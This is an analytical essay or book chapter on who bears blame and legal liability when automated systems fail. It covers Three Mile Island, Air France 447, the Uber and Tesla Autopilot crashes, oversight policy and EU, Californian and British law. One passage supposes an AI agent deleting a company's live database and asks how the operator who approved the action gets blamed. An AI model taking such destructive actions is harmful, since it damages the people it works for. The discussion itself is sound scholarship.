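In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) calls someone in that employee's position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure while having little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the person nearest to it.

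Some critics conclude that a nominal human in the loop can be worse than none. The arrangement is unfair to the person who takes the blame, and it may also endanger others. A company that can blame that person has less reason to fix the machine, and officials who think someone is watching a system may approve it when they would otherwise reject it. The danger is harder to establish than the unfairness because nobody can be sure what would have happened without the human.

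### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's main cases predate today's AI. In March 1979, two workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

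The *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them stalled the plane by pulling the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the reading as invalid,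 and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish argues that these people received a disproportionate share of the blame, not that they did nothing wrong. The pilots had enough time and information to save the plane. But "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error and not the designer's. Certification makes this worse because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

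Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. Moral crumple zones are therefore most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act. Three cases can't establish how common they are, and Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than verdicts, although the crash that opens her article did reach a court.

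### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own software was driving the car, a Volvo. Uber expected the safety driver at the wheel, a human on the loop, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

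| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay where it was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
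| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. The software also wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers, although Uber's drivers met them routinely and had practised with motorised dummies. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car didn't alert the driver when the pause began. By the time it ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the software would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

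The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

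The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again from six seconds before the crash until one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's information, but its records showed that she hadn't touched it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact, and it gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

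The NTSB also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's. The driver had completed the route 73 times and won a performance award. Uber knew that drivers used their phones, since it had caught 18 of them in the ten months to February 2018.

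Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

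Uber's driver was not entirely a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no control over the decisions that made her attention almost the only safeguard. Porter and colleagues hold that people should only be given roles they can realistically perform, and they cite instantly taking over a self-driving car as a role nobody can perform. The driver had more than an instant, but only if she stayed alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly. She was culpable, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure she shared with her employer.

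It is harder to say whether the safety driver's presence was worse than having no driver. Uber's software relied on her as the main defence in an emergency. If the seat had been empty, Uber could hardly have justified suppressing automatic braking, which would probably have saved Herzberg. But this is a guess about what Uber would have done. The same software without a driver would also have killed Herzberg, and on an earlier trip a safety driver had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit only a parked car.

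### How oversight can excuse a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. These policies rely on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from the experimental evidence that they mostly can't. The requirement then gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a tool that it couldn't defend on its merits by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the tool causes harm, the vendor can say that it only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official.

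Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives had done too little checking, but this explanation drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

The Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing also fits Green's argument. The court allowed judges to use the scores partly because judges could still reject them, but that protects a defendant only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

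Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, mainly responsible for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. An insurer held to this standard could test its oversight by planting errors in the files its doctors review, giving the doctors their usual few minutes per patient, and counting how many errors they caught.

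The proposal has some weaknesses. Reviewers who know they are taking part in a test may be unusually careful. A majority may approve a harsh system for detecting welfare fraud. Agencies would have to prove that algorithms work but not that existing human decisions do, though Huq shows that those decisions can be very inconsistent. Green wrote about governments, so a private insurer would face no public vote unless lawmakers imposed one. Still, his test would expose an arrangement like the two hundred unread forms before it harmed any patient.

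### What is the human for?

A test also needs a definition of success. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, find that lawmakers who require a human rarely say what they want that person to do. They identify nine possible roles, several of which one person may have at once:

- **Corrective:** fix errors and biases, or adapt a general recommendation to an unusual case.
- **Resilience:** take over or stop the system in an emergency.
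- **Justificatory:** give reasons for the decision.
- **Dignitary:** protect the dignity of the people it affects.
- **Accountability:** bear liability or censure.
- **Stand-in:** serve as proof that somebody has done something, or represent human values.
- **Friction:** slow the process down.
- **"Warm body":** keep a human job in existence.
- **Interface:** help people use the system.

The insurer's doctor can correct errors only if she has time, the patient's notes and the power to reject the recommendation. She can slow the process down just by taking her time, and she can take the blame just by having her name on the form. A law that merely requires "human review" therefore lets the insurer choose whichever of these roles costs it least, which may well be taking the blame.

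Laws are vague about the human's role. Crootof and two other law professors suggest that regulators are tempted to put a human in the loop because a human is easy to identify. Lawmakers also fall into what the professors call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice something that algorithms do badly and add a person who is supposed to do it well. But automation changes the person's job, often into one that people are bad at, such as staying vigilant. And if the law never states the human's purpose, nobody can judge whether adding a person has worked.

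Even a poor reviewer can be better than none at correcting errors. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, often with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Reviewers who let through so many false accusations were a poor safeguard, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the large gap counts against any general claim that weak oversight is worse than none.

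### Who pays for better oversight?

The natural reply to Elish and Green is to improve oversight instead of abandoning it. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to govern the whole system of people and machines, including its design, staffing and training. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this successfully. They take no side on whether a human or a machine should make the decisions.

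Uber's changes suggest that improvement is possible. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had put two people in each car, begun monitoring their attention live, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But Uber made these changes only after someone had died, and it now tested on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

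That delay is the main problem with the reply. The organisation that deploys a system usually decides how much time, information and power the overseer gets. It saves money by cutting the overseer's time, while other people suffer most of the harm and the overseer may take the blame. Uber removed the second operator to run more cars. Boeing misled the American aviation regulator about the 737 Max's flight-control software, so pilots got inadequate training materials, and two of the planes crashed. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green as saying that the people who oversee Gmail's spam protection also have many cases and a tight schedule.

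Public bodies can also shift blame onto the wrong person, even without a profit motive. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain had put it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. (He eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.) The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

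Better oversight is therefore possible, but organisations can't be relied on to provide it voluntarily. Either an outsider has to decide how much time and what powers the reviewer has, or the organisation has to bear more of the loss when oversight fails. *Humans Outside the Loop* takes the second approach and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape an AI product.

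Sometimes removing the human is the better remedy. Google's engineers decided they couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult situations, so they turned to cars that need no driver. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now has a safety record that supports their decision. However, removing the human works only once the machine can cope alone. A company that removes the reviewer from a less capable system saves a salary but doesn't fix the problem.

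### The operators of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents may become the next moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) objects to the way companies use the word "autonomous", because it suggests that a system needs no sustained supervision. Many such systems depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Medsker and Virmani argue that this work, which customers never see, exposes the workers to liability. If an agent deletes a company's live database, calling it autonomous also hides the role of the people who set its permissions, trained it and authorised its use.

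This argument rests on how such work is organised, not on a prosecution like the one in Tempe. But agents reproduce some of the conditions there. They can act faster than an operator can intervene, and the operator is the person closest to the accident. Records could make her position worse. A log may show that she clicked "approve" seconds before the deletion, while the agent's permission to delete anything is in a settings file that a manager approved months earlier. Investigators who read only the log will see her approval and miss the manager's. The records of design decisions that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for would help her, especially if they also showed how much time and information she had when she approved the action.

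## What legal liability covers and what it leaves out

A court has to decide who pays for a harm even when people disagree about who deserves the blame. The four main grounds for liability are carelessness by a person or company, a defective product, an employer's responsibility for what an employee did, and the commission of a crime. All four predate AI, and each is harder to apply when nobody can explain a machine's output or when the machine acted without instructions.

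### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The road ended at an intersection, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through it at about 62 mph. The car hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing off the road, killing her and severely injuring him. A jury later faulted Tesla's system for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*.

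McGee settled with the victims, but the claim against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to a jury in Miami. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla's strategy in such cases had been to blame the driver. That had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. It was harder to use against two bystanders who had never chosen to rely on the system. Still, Tesla had good grounds to blame McGee, who was speeding and overriding Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator.

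In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Singleton Schreiber. Florida makes each party pay only its own share of such losses, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million, or about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million even though the jury found the driver twice as responsible.

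Tesla argued that it owed less even if the verdict stood. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagreed about which compensatory damages counted. Using only Tesla's $43 million share would cap punitive damages at $129 million, for a total of $172 million. The plaintiffs' reading used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the cap at $387 million, too high to reduce the award.

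In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Business groups filed briefs for Tesla in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did too, and they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

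### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed her as a result. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, that state's rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill".

Negligence is easy to prove against McGee. Drivers owe a duty to people beside the road, a reasonable driver doesn't hunt for a phone at 62 mph, and the couple would have been safe if he had been watching. Proving negligence against a developer is much harder. The victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently and that this would have prevented the harm. An expert may be able to find the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from millions or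 billions of numbers set during training. The test results and internal warnings that might show carelessness are in the company's files, and by the time of the trial the company may have replaced the model several times.

Autonomy is less of a problem for negligence law than Matthias's argument about the Mars rover might suggest, because courts generally require a defendant to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. A company that releases a learning robot among pedestrians can foresee that it will hit one, even if it can't foresee which one or why. But if the company took reasonable care, it isn't negligent, and the injured pedestrian gets no compensation from it under negligence law.

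Negligence also doesn't require the defendant to deserve blame. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman having her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. She was doing her best, but the Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. Lord Denning acknowledged that she was legally liable without being morally at fault, and thought the risk should fall on her because she was insured. A hospital that does its best with an AI system it is not competent to run could be liable on the same principle.

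### Defective products

Under product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. In the United States, the defect may be in how the maker built the particular item, in the design of the whole line, or in the warnings.

Judge Bloom let the main claims in *Benavides* go to a jury, holding that reasonable jurors could find Autopilot's design defective. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored their attention too weakly. Both complaints are about decisions that made an inattentive driver dangerous, and Elish thinks investigators overlook such decisions when they blame the operator. The business groups object that the verdict creates a duty to install features that weren't standard in the industry. But if following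 custom were a complete defense, an industry could protect itself by agreeing to omit a safeguard.

Design claims usually depend on comparing the product with a safer alternative. That alternative is easy to describe for Autopilot, such as software that refuses to run on a road with cross traffic, or a camera that checks where the driver is looking. A patient harmed by a diagnostic model would struggle to say what other training would have made it recognise her tumour without missing somebody else's. She might do better to base her claim on something outside the model, such as the lack of a warning that it performs badly on patients like her.

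Product liability is only partly strict, because jurors deciding whether a design was safe enough consider much the same things as when they decide whether the designer was careful enough. A stricter rule applies to people who keep tigers or use explosives, who generally have to pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. A legislature could apply that rule to some AI systems. Victims would then not have to prove a defect, but they would still have to show that the system caused the harm. Makers would have to pay for every injury their system caused, even if it prevented more injuries than it caused.

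American courts have also disagreed about whether software by itself counts as a product. In the European Union, lawmakers have settled the matter.

### The European Union's new directive

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI system's developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

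Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Two of the directive's explanatory notes bear on the disputes in earlier cases. One says that foreseeable use includes misuse caused by a user's lack of concentration, and that a maker can't make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. A carmaker therefore could not rely on a screen of conditions telling the driver to stay alert. The other says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so the maker of a learning machine could not escape liability simply because the machine had learned something new.

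The directive also deals with the problem of proof. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
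- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Some cases will fit none of these. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The court then presumes what she has shown to be likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it is now at a disadvantage if it can't explain its own system, whereas under the ordinary rules of proof the victim was.

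If a similar crash happened in the EU with a car covered by the new rules, the driver's inattention would not reduce what the carmaker owed the victims, because a third party's fault doesn't limit the liability of the maker of a defective product. On the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would owe all $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million, though it could then try to recover part of the money from the driver. It would not owe the $200 million in punitive damages, since the directive provides only for compensation.

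Victims are most vulnerable to the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. An AI company might say that no known test would have revealed a particular failure. A claimant could answer that everybody knew such models fail unpredictably, and that the real defect was using one for a task where this was dangerous. This repeats Matthias's dispute about general and particular knowledge, which judges will have to settle case by case. Results will differ across Europe because member states may limit the defence. Finland excludes it, for example, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

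The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so the old rules continue to cover cars and software sold before then. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. An injured person generally can't sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline, judges will have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

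### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Under the new product liability directive, people can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. A job applicant rejected by biased software would therefore need another kind of claim, as would a patient who lost her insurance cover and paid for the hospital bed herself. The directive also helps little when the software is sound but the organisation using it is careless, as when an insurer gives its doctors two minutes for each file.

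The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

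In an October 2026 debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were reluctant, and that the AI Act and the product directive already covered certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that a fine punishes the company without compensating the victim. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that Europe already had a full rulebook. Benifei is right that regulation and compensation serve different purposes, but Kokalari could fairly reply that nobody yet knows how many victims the new product rules will leave uncompensated.

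### Employers, and the defence that the machine did it

An employer must usually pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them with care. If the insurer's doctor negligently signs a form without reading it, and he owed the patient a legal duty, the insurer pays. This benefits the patient, because the insurer has more money than the doctor, and it gives the insurer a reason to supervise him.

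AI disrupts this arrangement because software isn't an employee in law and can't commit a legal wrong. If a careful doctor reasonably relies on the tool, he has committed no wrong for the insurer to answer for. If the insurer removes the doctor, no employee can be negligent at that step. Replacing staff with software could therefore reduce this kind of liability as the software does more of the work. The victim can still sue the employer for its own negligence in choosing, testing or staffing the system, but she then faces the difficulties of proof that employer liability used to spare her. To prevent this, some lawyers would treat a company's software as they treat its employees, and ask whether a human would have been negligent in doing the same thing.

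Companies have tried to avoid liability by attributing errors to their AI systems. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable, finding it responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

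California has now ruled out that kind of argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, and covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars these defendants from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

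The law is narrow and mainly prevents a company from blaming its own software. It doesn't make anyone liable who took proper care, and defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault. A carmaker in McGee's case could not argue that Autopilot had acted on its own, but it could still blame McGee. A developer could also make much of the forbidden argument in a permitted form, by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

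### Crimes, and the person in the driving seat

For serious crimes, a prosecutor usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, or was at least far more careless than a civil negligence claim requires. The ordinary law of murder covers someone who deliberately uses a machine to kill. But when many people were each slightly careless, each person's carelessness may fall short of what a conviction requires.

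Criminal liability therefore tends to fall on the person closest to the harm, as it did on Uber's safety driver. In 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad ran a red light in California in a Tesla with Autopilot on, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. McGee, who also killed someone while using Autopilot, was only cited for careless driving.

Companies can commit crimes, but in many legal systems the prosecutor must first find a guilty individual inside the company. The manslaughter prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster failed in 1990 because no sufficiently senior person at the ferry company was personally guilty. Britain later created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends on a gross failure in how senior managers organised the company's activities. This offence suits AI systems better because a prosecutor can combine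 failures in testing, staffing and supervision without finding one engineer who was responsible for all of them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who counts as the driver. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or kills someone. This immunity ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so has run out. They remain responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

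The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives. It can be fined and lose its authorisation, and it can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving false information. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

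The Act wouldn't have protected McGee, because a system that needs constant supervision, as Autopilot did, doesn't count as self-driving. The Act does remove the worst feature of the safety driver's position, which is being punished for failing at a task people do badly. But its protection depends on how the car hands back control. If regulators allow too little time for this, the driver could become liable when she is least able to drive. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government has since said it aims to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Until then, British drivers remain liable under the ordinary rules.

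### Doctors and mock juries

Doctors who use AI face a problem that drivers don't, because rejecting the machine's advice can be as legally risky as following it. A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of a reasonable doctor, which courts have traditionally judged by customary practice. Under that test, she would seem to risk liability if she followed an unusual recommendation from a machine, and to avoid it by giving standard care instead.

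In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge how reasonable a doctor's treatment decision was after it harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged accepting the advice more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice. Participants seem to have given weight to the AI's advice as well as to medical custom, so the law may be less of a deterrent to using AI than lawyers had feared.

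An AI system's advice can become evidence against a radiologist who misses what it flagged. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, but only about half did if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient in the brain-bleed case. This is encouraging because doctors need that information to decide how far to trust an alert.

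Together these findings give a cautious doctor a reason to agree with the AI. A radiologist who orders a further scan after every alert protects herself in court, but her patients may get scans they don't need. If fear of being sued makes doctors defer to the AI, liability weakens the independent judgment that hospitals employ them to provide. The experiments can't show how often this happens. Participants read short summaries alone, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The studies also don't show how a jury would divide the blame if the patient had sued the AI's manufacturer as well.

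### Who answered for the crash

The Miami case shows how far legal liability can differ from the other kinds of responsibility. Tesla is liable for $243 million unless it wins its appeal, while McGee ended his liability by settling.

McGee was also culpable, because he knew he was driving and chose to look for his phone. The jury assigned him two thirds of the fault. It is harder to say whether anyone at Tesla was culpable. The jury awarded punitive damages, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jurors evidently thought the company deserved punishment beyond paying compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible. Even if the jurors were right, their verdict names no engineer or executive, so it doesn't establish who at Tesla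 deserved the blame.

Both McGee and Tesla owed the families an explanation. McGee could say what he had been doing, but Tesla had the data on what the car had detected. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said that its failure to produce the evidence earlier was an unintentional mistake (Fortune, 2025). The families might never have got this part of the explanation without suing. If Tesla had accepted their lawyers' offer to settle for $60 million, the families would have had their money sooner, but the public would probably have learned much less.

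McGee is the only party known to have felt responsible. Tesla said in a statement, quoted in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, that from the first day he "admitted and accepted responsibility". He also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a copilot and felt that it had failed him. Tesla used his acceptance of responsibility as a reason it should not pay. Its engineers may also have been troubled by the crash, but the court had no reason to ask them.

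### What payment cannot do

Defenders of liability can say that none of this matters much to an injured person. Angulo needs money for his injuries whether or not an engineer feels remorse. A company can pay without anyone solving the problem of many hands, and it can buy insurance so that there is money even after a disaster. The threat of paying also gives it a reason to take care. *Nettleship* shows that courts have long been willing to separate payment from blame. That is an advantage in a society full of complicated machines, because many victims would otherwise get nothing while people argued about culpability.

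The features that make payment practical also limit what it can express. An insurer can pay damages on someone's behalf but can't feel remorse for them. Companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, and many also pay for silence. The prospect of a lawsuit can even prevent an apology, which is why many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy against him in court. Punitive damages come closer to expressing blame. Florida, for example, doesn't let wrongdoers insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, because the insurer would then bear the punishment. But when a company is punished, its shareholders still pay, including those who bought their shares after the crash.

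An institution can provide both compensation and an explanation. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes, explaining them, and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. New claims fell afterwards, though other changes may have contributed. An AI developer or insurer could do the same, or a legislature could require an explanation as a condition of settling. Either measure would add to liability, because a court that can only award money can't require an explanation. But a legislature can't make anyone deserve blame, and if nobody was culpable, a larger payment doesn't change that.

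### Would liability make AI safer?

Liability plausibly deters carelessness, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for AI. Neither a large verdict nor a later improvement in the technology proves it. Tesla has improved its technology since 2019, but it had commercial and regulatory reasons to do so before any jury ruled against it.

Research in other fields suggests that liability could either increase or reduce safety. Active-duty American soldiers generally can't sue over treatment in military hospitals, although their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference and found that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less intensive hospital care without measurably worse results. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led to more treatment without making patients safer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied small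 aircraft after Congress ended manufacturers' liability for older planes. Accidents became less frequent, probably because pilots and owners took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Drivers using driver assistance could likewise take less care if they expect the manufacturer to pay, though a driver who risks killing himself already has a strong reason to watch the road. The case for making the manufacturer pay is stronger when the victim is a pedestrian, who can do very little to protect herself from someone else's car.

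A convincing study of whether liability makes AI safer would compare similar systems whose makers face different liability and count injuries per mile driven or per patient treated. Counting lawsuits would be misleading, because a rule that makes suing easier will produce more of them even if the products become safer. The new European rules offer a natural comparison, since a model put on sale in November 2026 falls under the old directive and one put on sale in January 2027 falls under the new one. The comparison would be imperfect, because newer products tend to be better and a company may redesign everything it sells at once. Researchers would therefore also need evidence from inside companies, such as whether what a failure might cost led them to delay a release, restrict where a system could run or pay for more reviewers. They would also have to count the harm done when companies withdrew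 useful systems or never released them, since patients would be no safer if injuries fell only because hospitals had stopped using a tool that found cancers.

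## Whether people still feel responsible when a machine shares the decision

When Paul Scharre was an Army Ranger on the Afghan border, a girl of five or six walked out of a village with two goats and slowly circled his sniper team. She was carrying a radio and reporting their position. Shooting her was never an option for Scharre. In Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, he says that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war would have killed her. Its programmers could prevent that by forbidding it to shoot children. But Scharre also asks what it would reveal about a society if it fought a war and nobody "slept uneasy at night afterwards", and better programming doesn't answer that question.

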